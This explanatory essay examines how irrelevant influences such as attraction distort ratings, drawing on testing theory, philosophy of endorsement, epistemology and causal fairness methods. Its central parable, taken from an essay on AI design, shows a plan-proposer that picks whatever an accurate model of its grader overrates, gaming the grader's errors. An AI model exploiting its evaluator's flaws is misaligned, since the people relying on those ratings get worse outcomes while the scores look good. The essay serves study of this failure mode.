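# Unendorsed factors in evaluation: how attraction and other irrelevant influences distort judgements of plans

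## The mother, the gym teacher and the terms of the problem

An employer ranks applicants, a teacher marks essays, a parent decides which of two after-school plans would be better for her son. An unendorsed factor is anything that changes how someone rates an option, even though that person would not, on reflection, accept it as relevant. Handwriting is an example when the marker of an essay has to judge only the argument, and so are an applicant's looks for most jobs. Philosophers ask what it is to disown an influence on one's own judgement, psychologists run experiments on how such influences work and whether people notice them, and decision theorists calculate how errors in ratings affect a choice among many options. Specialists in educational testing have their own terms for much the same thing.

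The phrase "unendorsed factors" comes from a 2022 essay on the design of AI systems, as does its standard example, a mother with a crush on her child's gym teacher.

### The parable

A boy has been wasting his time at school and getting into trouble. His mother wants him to take his education seriously and have a good life. The story grants her an unrealistic power over his motives: she can make him care, very strongly, about doing whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well. (A second child in the story cares about hard work and good behaviour themselves, and the two boys later come apart.)

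Each day the boy chooses a plan by evaluating his options with a mental model of his mother, rather than asking her. The model is good enough to predict what she would approve of. It goes through each plan's contents, predicts the consequences, produces one sub-rating for hard work and another for good behaviour, and adds the two. The boy then carries out the plan with the highest total among those he could think of.

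At first the boy studies and behaves, and his mother starts to relax. Then he gets a little cleverer and his model of her improves. His mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so she mistakenly rates plans that keep the boy near the teacher somewhat higher than the work and behaviour in them justify, without noticing that she does so. The boy need not know about the crush. His model predicts that she will rate such plans highly, so he puts a little less effort into his work and spends a little more time around the gym.

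The boy consults a model of his mother, and her misjudgement reaches his choices only because the model is accurate about her crush. Had he understood her less well and left the crush out, he would have kept choosing plans with more work in them. Improving the model does not help, since a faithful model of a judge reproduces her mistakes along with her good sense. The same terms describe the mother's own rating and the model's copy of it, so for simplicity the discussion from here on refers only to the mother.

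The essay was an argument about the design of AI systems in which one part proposes plans and another part grades them. The mother stood in for the grader. Her mistake is also an ordinary human one, since any parent might think a little too well of a plan because of who runs it. The crush and its effect are assumptions of the story, and experiments would have to show whether attraction really affects ratings of this kind, and by how much.

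### The terms

An *evaluation* is a rating that someone gives to an option in answer to a particular question about it. An "8" from the mother is impossible to interpret without knowing whether she was thinking about hard work, good behaviour or the bus fare. The *evaluator* is the person, group or program that gives the rating. The *target* is what the evaluator wants the rating to measure, which here is how hard the boy will work and how well he will behave if he follows the plan.

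The target covers only part of what the mother cares about. She wants her son to have a good life, but a plan of constant study might earn full marks on both of her sub-ratings and still leave him without friends.

A *factor* is any feature of the option, the evaluator or the setting that changes the rating. The hours of homework in a plan are a factor, and so is the mother's tiredness when she hears about it. Her attraction to the teacher is a feature of the evaluator, but it affects the rating only when the option involves the teacher. The word "factor" is neutral, and most of the factors behind a typical rating are legitimate.

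An *unendorsed factor* is one that the evaluator would not, on reflection, accept as relevant to the question asked. If a friend asked the mother whether her attraction to the man makes her son more likely to do his homework, she would presumably say no. The definition depends on what she would say if she considered the matter, so a factor can be unendorsed even if the evaluator doesn't know it exists.

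*Corruption* is the part of a rating that is due to unendorsed factors. The term does not imply bribery or bad faith. Corruption can lower a rating as well as raise it. For example, a mother might mark down the chemistry club only because she can't stand the chemistry teacher.

Testing specialists will recognise most of this. Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in scores that come from something other than the construct, the attribute a test is supposed to capture. The construct corresponds to the target. In one of his examples, some musicians doing a sight-reading exercise already know the piece. Their scores are "invalidly high" because they do not reflect skill at sight-reading. Messick used "score" to include judgements and ratings of performance as well as test results, so his account covers the mother's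 total.

He also described this excess variance as reliable, which matters in her case because the crush raises her ratings whenever the teacher appears, rather than scattering them at random. She would probably overrate the same plan on Monday and again on Thursday, so her consistency is no evidence that the rating is sound, and averaging several of her ratings would not remove the error.

In the sight-reading exercise, the irrelevant advantage belongs to the musician, and the examiner may correctly mark what he hears, whereas in the mother's case the irrelevant influence acts on the evaluator. The 2014 edition of *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three American professional bodies (AERA, APA and NCME), also covers influences on the evaluator. Under its guidance, people who validate a test that relies on judges should find out whether the judges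 apply the intended criteria or respond to irrelevant things, such as handwriting when they are supposed to be marking an essay's content.

Messick distinguished irrelevant variance from construct underrepresentation, in which an assessment leaves out important parts of what it should measure. If the mother means to judge her son's whole life at school, her neglect of his friendships is a fault of the second kind. She could fix it by adding a sub-rating for friendships, but this would do nothing about the crush, which could inflate the new sub-rating as easily as the old ones.

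### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. The mother is choosing between two plans for her son's afternoons, and she gives each a score out of 10 for hard work and another for good behaviour. Plan A is supervised study in the school library. Plan B is an after-school club that the gym teacher runs.

| | Plan A (library) | Plan B (teacher's club) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard work | 8 | 7 |
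| Good behaviour | 8 | 8 |
| Total from endorsed factors | 16 | 15 |
| Added by attraction | 0 | 2 |
| Rating the mother arrives at | 16 | 17 |

Plan B wins by 17 to 16, even though plan A is better on work and equal on behaviour. The mother does not see the row for attraction. She has the impression that the club would do her son good, perhaps because the work in it seems to her a 9, or because work and behaviour each seem a point better than they are. The total is the same either way, and she cannot feel that it is inflated.

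The effect on the choice takes one line of algebra. Write *E* for the total that a plan earns from endorsed factors and *C* for the corruption, so that the rating is *E* + *C*. Plan B beats plan A when

*C*(B) − *C*(A) > *E*(A) − *E*(B).

In the example the left side is 2 and the right side is 1, so the corruption changes the decision. If attraction added only half a point, the mother would still overrate the club, but she would choose the library. She would also choose the library if the gym teacher supervised it as well and attraction added 2 points to each plan, because plan A would win by 18 to 17. Corruption can therefore affect every rating on the list without changing the decision. It changes the decision only if it favours a worse option over the best one by more than the gap between their uncorrupted ratings.

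A rating can also be wrong without being corrupt. Suppose the boy copies his homework from a friend in the library, so that plan A deserves only a 5 for hard work. The mother does not know this, so her 8 is a mistake, but she based it on things she would stand by as relevant, such as the quiet of the room and the hours he would spend there. If her view of the club is accurate apart from the 2 points, the true totals are 13 for the library and 15 for the club, and the crush has led her to the better plan, even though the 2 points are still corruption. So she cannot tell whether an unendorsed factor influenced her rating just by seeing how the chosen plan turns out. She would need to know what her rating would have been without it.

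### Three questions about two points

A teacher's looks have nothing to do with homework, and in the parable the extra 2 points are stipulated to be an error. A real case would be less clear. The qualities that attract the mother to the teacher, perhaps his patience or good humour, might also make him good with a class, and then some of the 2 points could be deserved. Settling this requires an account of what it means to endorse or reject an influence, and a way to tell whether a given feature bears on the target.

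How the crush added points to the club's rating is a question about the mother's psychology, and even a complete answer would not by itself show that the points are an error. She might also be certain that her crush should not affect the rating but not know how it does, which would make its effect hard to remove. If she suspects a bias and takes off 1 point, the two plans tie at 16. If she takes off 3, she underrates the club.

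Even if the mother's feelings stay the same, the damage they do depends on who is choosing and from how many plans. If the only options are the library and the club, she loses 1 point by her own standards. But the boy can think of more plans. Suppose he considers spending every afternoon as the gym teacher's assistant, which deserves a 4 for work and a 7 for behaviour, and suppose attraction adds more points the more a plan involves the teacher, in this case 7. The plan scores 18 and beats both of the others, although its endorsed total is only 11, which is 5 below the library's. Even a chooser with no interest in the teacher would be more likely to pick an overrated plan as the list grew longer, an effect that decision theorists call the optimizer's curse. The problem is worse with the boy, because he wants only a high rating, so a plan his mother overrates suits him as well as a good one.

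## What it means not to endorse an influence

Whether the mother's crush counts as an unendorsed factor depends on what she would say "on reflection", and philosophers disagree about what reflection involves and how far to trust it. She might reach one answer after thinking about the gym teacher for a minute and another after a year with every relevant fact available. The main accounts come from work on free will, justice and the nature of value, so they need some adapting before they apply to a rating.

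### Accounts of endorsement

Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) starts from the observation that people have desires about their own desires. Smith and Sayre-McCord (2014), in *Desires and Beliefs*, cite it as the classic source for the idea that a person can identify with some of her desires but not others. Watson's anthology *Free Will* (1982) reprinted Frankfurt's essay next to *Free Agency*, Watson's 1975 reply.

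A desire to do something is a first-order desire. If a person wants one of those desires to be the one that moves her to act, she has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. He illustrates this with two drug addicts who have the same irresistible craving. One hates his addiction and always struggles against it without success. He wants his desire to abstain to prevail, and by siding with that desire he withdraws from the craving, so he can sensibly say that the force moving him is not his own. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may reason cleverly about how to get the drug, but he does not care which of his desires prevails. Applied to ratings, this would mean that the mother endorses an influence when she wants it to affect her rating.

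Watson objected that second-order volitions are only more desires. Bringing them into a conflict adds contenders without explaining why any of them represents the person, who might not care which of her second-order desires wins. She would then be a wanton one level up, and a third-order desire would raise the same problem again. Frankfurt had foreseen this and argued that someone can commit herself decisively to a desire, after which no question about higher orders remains. Watson thought this arbitrary, because refusing to consider higher orders does not give the last desire any special authority. If the mother wants to rate fairly but also wants to be a woman who follows her heart, we cannot tell which wish is more truly hers by counting levels.

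Watson instead separated wanting from valuing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing anything good in it. His values are the principles and ends that he would put forward "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment" as part of a good and defensible life. This distinction suits ratings rather well, because a rating is a judgement about a plan, not an urge. But the mother must still work out when she is cool and free of self-deception.

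In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a way to justify principles of justice without looking for one privileged layer of the mind. A person begins with her considered judgements, setting aside those she made hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when she stood to gain from the answer. She then looks for principles that account for the rest. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, she may revise either, and she goes back and forth until they fit. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

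The mother could treat her own ratings in this way. She believes that a man's looks don't help anyone learn algebra, and she notices that she rates the club higher when he runs it. To keep the extra points, she would need a principle that she could accept in other cases too. Presumably she would not raise a plan's score for hard work because a neighbour fancied the chemistry teacher, so she has to remove the extra points.

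The premise here is that a judgement is justified by fitting with a person's other beliefs, after she has adjusted both. Richard Brandt objected in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that this procedure might only reshuffle her prejudices. Defenders reply that she should also test her beliefs against rival theories and the arguments for them, a method known as wide reflective equilibrium. This gives her more chances to discover a prejudice, but one that fits with enough of her other beliefs could survive.

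Ideal-advisor views deal with bad starting points by improving the person who does the reflecting. In *Facts and Values* (1986), Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what she would want her actual self to want if she had full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. In *Moral Realism*, also from 1986, he described Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie does not know that he is dehydrated, and a better-informed Lonnie would want him to have clear fluids instead. Michael Smith made a similar proposal about reasons for action in *The Moral Problem* (1994), but his fully rational person also has desires that form a coherent and unified whole. On these views, the mother's crush is unendorsed if her better-informed self would advise her not to count it.

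But there is more than one way to construct such an advisor. David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) both raised problems with giving one person vivid knowledge of all the lives she might lead. A mother who first learns what years of loneliness would be like, and then what the teacher's company would be like, may react differently from one who learns about them in the opposite order. Smith's coherence requirement can also be met in more than one way, since she could give up the crush or rearrange her other desires around it. Each resulting advisor is the mother as she would be if she knew more and reasoned better, but they may give her different advice. Choosing between them seems to require a prior view of which influences ought to count, which the advisor was meant to provide.

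### The same two points, two different questions

The easiest case is the mother in the parable, who does not know about her crush and so cannot have formed a volition about it in particular. She may still have a general wish to be moved only by what helps her son, since Frankfurt allowed that desires may be unconscious and that people often live up to their higher-order volitions without forethought. If she lacks even that wish, she is a wanton with respect to the crush, meaning that she neither backs nor rejects it. The crush is still unendorsed, because she would reject it if she noticed it. Watson's cool moment and Rawls's search for a principle give the same result.

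The advisor would know about the crush, but the mother needs her to say whether it bears on the target, not whether giving in to it would lead to a better choice this time. When the crush happens to lead the mother to the better plan, as it did when the boy copied his homework in the library, an advisor who cared about the boy might be glad, answer the second question instead, and tell her to leave her rating alone.

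Now suppose that the mother knows about her feelings and defends them. She is often lonely, she enjoys talking to the teacher at the gate, and she says that her own happiness is a good reason to prefer the club. Watson would not have to treat her attraction as foreign to her. He points out that people value some activities, such as eating a good meal, largely because they have an appetite for them, and that they may regard losing the appetite as itself a loss. The mother can hold a similar view of her feelings for the teacher even when he is nowhere near. She endorses being moved by them, and none of the accounts gives an obvious reason to overrule her.

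What she endorses depends on the question. Her happiness is relevant to "what is best for this family?", because she is part of the family. It isn't relevant to "will he work hard?", and she would probably agree. Endorsement therefore depends on the person, the factor and the question, so the same person can endorse a factor in one rating but not in another.

Vavova (2016) makes a parallel point about beliefs in *Irrelevant Influences*, arguing that no type of factor, whether genetic, social or historical, is irrelevant to every belief. In her example, Elise's birth in San Francisco may have influenced her views on gay rights without bearing on whether those views are true, but it does bear on someone else's belief about where she was born.

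In the earlier example, suppose the mother is rating what is best for the family, and her happiness really is worth the 2 points that attraction added to the club. She can then give her happiness its own row, and the club still wins by 17 to 16, without corruption. But if she passes on the same 17 as a measure of her son's work and behaviour, 2 of the points are corrupt.

Admitting the factor and giving it its own row does not guarantee that it won't affect the other rows. The mother could add 2 points for her happiness while her attraction was still making the work at the club seem better than it is, and the club would then get 19. She could also exaggerate how happy a few conversations at the gate would make her, so even a rating of what is best for the family can be distorted. And if she waits until a friend mentions the crush to decide that she was rating what is best for the family,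 she has changed the question to keep her answer. She can avoid this by deciding which question she is answering before she rates anything.

### When reflection approves the crush

A third mother is so infatuated with the teacher that she defends her rating even as an answer to the question about hard work. She says she has thought about it and considers her feelings for the teacher an excellent guide to what will make her son study.

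The mother resembles Frankfurt's willing addict, who is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive his craving if it faded. On Frankfurt's account, the addict has made his desire his own, and the mother has done the same with her crush. This is less damaging to Frankfurt than it looks, because he wanted to explain when a person's will is her own, and he said explicitly that people can form second-order volitions capriciously, with no serious thought. His theory may be right that the crush is the mother's own and still be a poor test of whether it predicts anything about homework.

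Watson discussed a problem closer to the mother's. He noticed that a desire can "colour" a person's evaluations, so that she thinks its object worthwhile only while the desire lasts. Afterwards she is likely to regret its influence and to think that she should guard against such desires. If the mother's infatuation lasts one school term, she can correct her judgement in the summer holidays, but if it lasts ten years, she may have no calm period in which to do so. Watson accepted that such effects make it hard to identify a person's values.

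Rawls's advice to set aside judgements from which one stands to gain would help her if she followed it, but she may not believe she has anything to gain. She may also have principles that fit her rating very well. For instance, she might hold that boys work for men they admire, and that a mother's admiration is the best sign of which men those are. This is an example of Brandt's worry. Wide reflective equilibrium would require her to consider evidence against the second principle, but she might find reasons to dismiss it.

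The ideal advisor does best here because how hard a boy works is a matter of fact. An advisor with full information would know how many hours he would study under each plan and whether his mother's feelings had anything to do with it. Different ways of idealizing the mother may lead to different desires, but they wouldn't change the number of hours. These differences would matter much more if she asked what was best for the family, since the answer depends partly on how much the advisor would come to care about the teacher's company. So the objection that there are many possible advisors has little force when the question is factual, but a good deal more when the answer depends on the evaluator's own values.

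The infatuated mother cannot consult this advisor. By this standard, her crush is unendorsed because she would reject its influence if she knew the facts, but she may have no way of finding that out just by thinking harder.

### Huckleberry Finn and the disowned feeling

A fourth mother might make the opposite mistake. She knows about her warm feelings for the gym teacher, is embarrassed by them, and takes 2 points off the club. She has not realised that her warmth is largely a response to how he treats boys who have fallen behind, which she has often watched while waiting at the gate. His patience gets them to work, and the club deserved its 17. Her correction lowers it to 15, so she sends her son to the library.

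The standard example of a good influence that someone disowns is from Mark Twain. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) discusses an episode in which Huck is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery. As their raft nears the place where Jim will be legally free, Huck becomes tormented by guilt about wronging Jim's owner, Miss Watson. When Jim says he will arrange to steal his own children if he cannot buy them, Huck is horrified and sets off in the canoe to report him. Jim calls out that Huck is the best friend he has ever had. Two men hunting for runaways then ask Huck whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell them the truth but cannot. He says the man is white, and believes he has acted weakly and wickedly.

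Bennett stresses that every reason Huck considers favours turning Jim in. Huck has principles about property and gratitude, and against them only a feeling, which he never turns into an argument. When Jim calls him a friend, Huck paddles more slowly, without thinking about what friends owe each other. *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn (1975)*, a reply, takes Bennett's view to be that a victory for sympathy may be good but is also a victory of irrationality over reason.

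Nomy Arpaly disagrees with that verdict on Huck. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), she argues that his reluctance is more than blind emotion. Huck has seen Jim hope, worry and care about other people, and has come to see him as a person much like himself. Huck never states this as a reason, but he responds to it, and it is what makes betraying Jim wrong. Arpaly therefore gives Huck moral credit for an act that he himself condemns.

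Arpaly makes the same argument about ordinary rationality. Emily, a graduate student, firmly believes she should finish a doctorate in chemistry, yet she feels restless and sad. The programme does not suit her talents or character, and she has registered the signs of this but gives them no weight when she deliberates. If she leaves because of her feelings, she will think she is being irrational, but Arpaly thinks she may be acting more rationally than if she had stayed. Arpaly's premise is that people can respond to good reasons without recognising them as reasons, and can overlook or misjudge those same reasons when they form a considered judgement.

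Feelings are still not generally reliable. In one of Bennett's examples, a sick child clings to his mother and screams when she tries to hand him to the doctor. Out of sympathy she wants to keep hold of him, but it would probably be wrong for her to give in. She and Huck both feel a strong pull against their considered judgement, and neither could tell from the pull alone whether to follow it. Huck's feeling responds to something that matters to his decision, whereas the mother's responds to her child's terror, which has little to do with whether he needs a doctor.

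A defender of reflection can reply that Huck has hardly reflected. As Bennett notes, the only principles Huck knows are those of rural Missouri, and he has never thought to question them. With more information and other principles to compare them with, he might well come to endorse his sympathy for Jim. The embarrassed mother needs to learn only that her warmth is a response to the teacher's patience, and that boys work harder for him because of it. She can then endorse his patience as a factor and still reject her attraction, as far as she can separate the two.

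The reply is a good one, but it defends reflection by appealing to what a person would think if she had the facts. Her actual disowning of an influence is therefore only fallible evidence that the influence is irrelevant. The reply is also better supported in the mother's case than in Huck's. Whether a better-informed Huck would be bound to change his mind depends on whether reason alone can lead people to the same moral conclusions, as Smith hoped, and many philosophers doubt that it can. Whether a teacher's patience produces homework is a causal question, which she will not answer by examining her values.

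For a factual target, the most workable reading of the definition is that a factor is unendorsed if an evaluator who knew what her response was tracking, and how that affected the target, would reject it as an answer to the question asked. This reading is fairly demanding, since evaluators seldom know this much.

### What learning of an influence demands

Suppose a friend tells the mother, "You only like that club because of him." *You just believe that because* (White, 2010) distinguishes two meanings of this "because". White believes, for example, that an acquaintance's baby is a boy because he remembers that it is called Owen. The memory helps to cause his belief and is also a ground for it, meaning a reason that might justify it. Likewise, the mother's knowledge that the club sets aside an hour for homework is both a cause of her opinion and a ground for it, while her crush is only a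 cause. But if she also has good grounds, it is not obvious why she should care about a further cause.

Vavova's main case is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose to do his graduate work at Oxford rather than Harvard. He later realised that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction (roughly, between statements true by meaning alone and those that depend on how the world is), while Harvard students tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed Cohen, since having studied at Oxford is no evidence for the distinction. Yet influences of this kind shape almost everyone's beliefs. People would have very few beliefs left if they gave up all those shaped this way, but if they never had to give any up, they could ignore the discovery that someone had hypnotised them into a belief.

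To find the difference, Vavova imagines an experiment on pet therapy. A participant watches a short video, reads some data, and becomes convinced that the therapy helps chronically ill elderly patients. The experimenters then tell her that the video gave half of the participants subliminal cues that made them misread the data, but they won't say which half. The participant cannot reasonably argue that because pet therapy works and she believes it works, she must not have received the cues. An experimenter could reasonably argue in much the same way, because although she might also have been primed at some time, this is possible only in the sense that almost anything is, whereas the participant has evidence that her own chance of having been primed is about 50 percent.

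Vavova derives from this her Good Independent Reason Principle, which requires a person to revise her confidence in a belief, insofar as she can, to the extent that she has good independent reason to think she is mistaken about it. Being mistaken includes being irrational, unreliable or overconfident as well as being wrong. A reason is independent if she still has it after setting aside the belief and the evidence and arguments for it. Cohen had thought the two universities equally good at training philosophers, so once he sets aside his view of the distinction, he has no reason to suppose that the error lies at Harvard, and he should become less confident. He could keep his belief if he had evidence that Harvard's professors were unusually charismatic and their students more easily swayed.

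On this principle, the mother has to change her rating only if she has some reason to expect that her crush has led her astray. That reason could be evidence that attraction tends to raise ratings of this kind, or the memory that she thought the club a waste of time until he took it over. She cannot rule out the crush's influence by reviewing the club's merits and finding them as impressive as before, because her view of those merits is in doubt.

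How far she should revise depends on the strength of her evidence. Vavova says that a 70 percent chance of having been primed should worry the participant more than a 30 percent chance. Suppose the mother knows that the crush added either 2 points to the club's rating or nothing, and that her rating of the library is sound. If there is a 50 percent chance that it added 2 points, the expected effect is 1 point, and the two plans tie at 16. At 70 percent it is 1.4 points, so the club falls to 15.6 and she should choose the library. At 30 percent it is 0.6, and the club stays ahead with 16.4. In practice she will rarely know either the size of the effect or its probability. Vavova accepts that people sometimes get evidence of error that they cannot correct for, because they do not know how the influence has affected them.

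White was more doubtful that irrelevant influences are a special problem. According to Vavova, he argued that they are worrying only when they indicate something else that is worrying, especially disagreement with other intelligent people. The mother's sister, who feels nothing for the teacher, may give the club 15, and perhaps that disagreement is what should trouble the mother. Vavova replies that the worry remains even without disagreement if everyone shares the same bias. If every parent at the school had a crush on the teacher, their agreement about his club would be poor evidence that it was good for their children.

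White also warned against requiring people to show, on independent grounds, that their thinking is reliable. Nobody could meet that standard for all their beliefs at once, so he concluded that it must sometimes be legitimate to rely on one's own reasoning without independent support. Vavova shares his worry about the standard but does not draw the same conclusion. Her principle applies only when the mother has positive reason to think that she is a bad judge of after-school clubs, so she does not first have to prove that she is a good one. This seems the better rule for ratings, since an evaluator who had to establish her own reliability before trusting any score would never finish.

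In *Etiological information and diminishing justification*, Silva (2018) gives more weight to information about a belief's origin. His example is a theist who learns that her faith is due to her religious upbringing. Silva argues that this information can by itself affect how well her belief is justified, as well as making it blameless for her to become slightly less confident. If he is right, the mother may have to become somewhat less confident as soon as she accepts what her friend says.

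Often she will have only a suspicion. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", in which learning about an irrelevant factor is a cause for worry but does not justify giving up the belief. He argues that such cases can still provide a practical reason to investigate. A friend's teasing remark may not justify taking even half a point off the club's score, but it is reason enough to ask someone who has never met the teacher for an opinion of his timetable.

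## Telling an irrelevant factor from a relevant one

If a friend who has never met the gym teacher gives his club 15 and the mother gives it 17, his looks are an obvious possible explanation, but the friend may instead be a stricter marker, or may not know how patient he is with boys who have fallen behind. It would be more informative to ask how the mother would rate the same club if a man she did not find attractive ran it in exactly the same way.

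### The counterfactual test

Write *V* for the target, *U* for the suspected factor and *R* for the rating that the mother arrives at, which in the earlier example was *E* + *C*. Then

*R* = *f*(*V*, *U*),

where *f* stands for whatever goes on in her head. The factor *U* corrupts the rating if changing *U* while holding *V* fixed changes *R*. If *u* is the teacher's actual appearance and *u*₀ is one that would leave her cold, the size of the corruption is

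*C* = *f*(*V*, *u*) − *f*(*V*, *u*₀).

For the club this is 17 − 15, or 2 points.

The target has to stay fixed because the teacher's looks might also affect the boy. Suppose the boys at the school find him glamorous and turn up to his club more often because of it, and that those who turn up more do more work. A causal graph, which is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, would then contain two paths:

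- teacher's looks → mother's feelings → rating
- teacher's looks → boy's attendance → boy's effort → rating

In judging how hard the boy will work, the man's looks are relevant through their effect on the boy's attendance, but not through their effect on his mother's feelings. To use an invented score, the boy might come less often under a plainer man and deserve only a 5 for work.

| Rating of the club | Actual teacher | Plainer teacher, effort held fixed | Plainer teacher, effort free to change |
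|---|---|---|---|
| Hard work | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Good behaviour | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Added by attraction | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Rating | 17 | 15 | 13 |

The teacher's looks make a difference of 4 points, but only 2 of them are corruption. The other 2 reflect work the boy really would do.

Computer scientists who study discrimination by algorithms have worked out similar tests in detail. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, count a prediction about a person as fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. To check this, they use a causal model and what they know about the person to estimate the background circumstances that the person's group did not cause. They then change the group in the model and recalculate everything that depends on it, including the prediction.

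This test lets the target vary. Suppose prejudiced employers turn away members of one group, who then default on loans more often. A lender who applies the test cannot base decisions on the risk of default itself, because group membership is one of its causes. By the same standard, the mother would have to give the same rating in the "actual teacher" column and the last column, and so ignore work that her son really does. The test makes sense for a lender who does not want to pass on other people's prejudice, but it is too strict for someone who only wants to know how hard a boy will work.

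Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, allow a protected attribute, such as gender, to affect a decision through certain variables. They call a variable "resolving" if the attribute influences it in a way that "we accept as non-discriminatory". A decision shows unresolved discrimination if a causal path runs from the attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. If the true outcome is the only resolving variable, the attribute may affect a prediction only by affecting the outcome. The mother's test has the same form, with her son's work and behaviour as the outcome.

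### Choosing the paths and the comparison

Which paths "we accept" is a judgement that the graph alone can't settle, as a well-known case about admissions to Berkeley shows. The college admitted a smaller share of its female applicants than of its male ones, but women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjusting for this their acceptance rate was slightly higher than men's. Kilbertus and colleagues treat department choice as resolving. A critic who believed that schools had steered girls away from the less competitive departments could draw the same arrows and reject that path. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), which contains a version of the same work, describes such decisions as deliberate judgement calls by the person who builds the model.

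The mother has an easier time, because once she has settled on a factual target, any path that runs through it counts. But she could still go wrong by ruling out everything that involves her feelings. Suppose her crush leads her to volunteer at the club twice a week, and her son works harder when she is in the room. The teacher's looks then affect the boy's effort through her feelings, and she should count that path, even though the same feelings can also inflate her opinion of the club.

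Drawing the right graph is also difficult. Suppose a neighbour has recorded the mother's ratings of many clubs, along with each teacher's appearance and patience and the work her son did there. If the handsome teachers are usually the patient ones, the record may fit equally well whether the mother responds to patience or to looks. Kilbertus and colleagues proved more generally that two different causal stories can produce identical statistics when only one of them involves unresolved discrimination. Some additional assumptions would rule this out, but the neighbour could not check them from the same record.

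An experiment would help, but the school can't change the teacher's face. Kilbertus and colleagues recommend working with a proxy instead, meaning something observable that depends on the attribute, such as a name or a photograph. The school could print the club's brochure with and without the teacher's picture. The same mother couldn't judge both versions afresh, so the school would have to give them to different mothers at random and compare the average ratings. The result would show how much the picture changes ratings on average, but not whether it added 2 points to this mother's rating.

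*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that a counterfactual test cannot begin until someone has chosen which imaginary worlds to consider and how to measure their closeness to the actual one. When the test is applied to a single person, such as the gym teacher, this means deciding what else changes with his looks. He may owe some of his confidence to them, and that confidence may help him control a class. If the imagined plainer man is just as confident, the test measures the effect of a face. If he is less confident, the boys may also behave worse, and the tester then has to hold their behaviour fixed as well.

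If the mother learns that the photograph affects her, she might try to ignore it, but this would not be enough. In a simplified version of an example from Kilbertus and colleagues, let *M* be the club's merits and let *P* be 1 if the brochure has a photograph and 0 if not. The photograph adds *β* points to her impression of the club, so that her impression is *X* = *M* + *βP*. She bases her rating on the impression, with weight *a*, and on the photograph directly, with weight *b*:

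*R* = *aX* + *bP* = *aM* + (*aβ* + *b*)*P*.

The photograph has no overall effect only if *b* = −*aβ*. With *a* = 1 and *β* = 2, she has to subtract 2 points whenever she sees the photograph. If she ignores it, *b* is 0 and the 2 points stay in her impression.

Kusner and colleagues give a similar example about car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to like red cars. Members of one race also buy more red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer who ignores race and charges more for red cars will overcharge members of that race. To price the policies fairly, the insurer has to take race into account when using a car's color to estimate how aggressive its driver is.

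### Near relatives of corruption

Random noise can look like corruption but needs a different remedy. Suppose the mother rates the library on five evenings and gives it 15, 17, 16, 14 and 18. Perhaps the phone rang on one evening and dinner burned on another. She would not accept either as a reason for a rating, but such accidents favour no particular plan, so their effects average out, and the average of the five ratings is the 16 that the library deserves. Averaging would not remove the effect of her crush.

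She might also have a false belief about consequences, as when she did not know that her son was copying his homework in the library. She would have made that mistake whatever the gym teacher looked like, but a phone call to the school might have corrected it. The two problems can overlap. Suppose she doesn't know that the club has dropped its homework hour, because she likes the teacher and never checked the timetable. She would have checked it if he had been plainer. The counterfactual test would count that mistake as corruption, even though his looks affected her rating through an ordinary false belief.

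A lenient mother who gives every plan 3 points too many has a constant bias, which leaves the ranking intact, just as attraction did when the gym teacher supervised both plans. She may disown her leniency, but it does no harm until she compares her ratings with something outside the list. Suppose she has no crush but has promised to pay the bus fare for any plan that scores at least 18. She gives the library 19 and the club 18, so she pays for both, although neither would have reached 18 without the extra points.

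The hardest case is a proxy that carries real evidence. The mother has to judge her son's future effort from signs, although the formula makes it look as if she could consult *V* directly. Suppose eight out of ten clubs with a homework rota on the wall get boys to do their homework, compared with four out of ten clubs without one. She would be sensible to give a club more points for having a rota. But if somebody hung a rota in a club where no one did any homework, her rating would rise while *V* stayed the same. Taken literally, the test would count the rota as corruption, along with most of the evidence evaluators use.

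So the test must also require that *U* does not help to predict *V*, given everything else the evaluator knows. The rota does help, and the mother would go on using rotas after learning all this. Once she knows how often her son will turn up, the teacher's face doesn't help her predict anything more about his homework. An evaluator can also give a good proxy too much weight. If the mother is so fond of neat charts that she gives a club 4 points for its rota, when the rota's record as a predictor supports only 1, the other 3 points are corruption.

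### Whether choices reveal values

All this assumes that somebody knows what the mother is trying to judge. Suppose an outsider sees only her choices and wants to work out both what she values and where her judgement goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this is impossible without further assumptions, even if the outsider knows what she would do in every situation. They were writing about AI systems that learn what people want by watching them, but the argument applies to any observer.

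They divide a person into two parts. A reward function *W* records how much she values each action in each situation. A planner *p*, which contains all her skill and biases, turns those values into behaviour. A pair (*p*, *W*) fits her when *p*(*W*) = *π*, where *π* is her complete behaviour. Every reward function fits her when paired with some planner, because there is always a planner that produces *π* whatever values it receives.

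Several quite different mothers would therefore choose the gym teacher's club.

| What she values | How she decides |
|---|---|
| Her son's work and behaviour | Sensibly, except that attraction adds points |
| Her son's work and behaviour, and the teacher's company | Without error |
| Nothing | By producing the same behaviour whatever her values are |
| Her son's idleness and bad behaviour | By reversing her values, then deciding like the mother in the top row |

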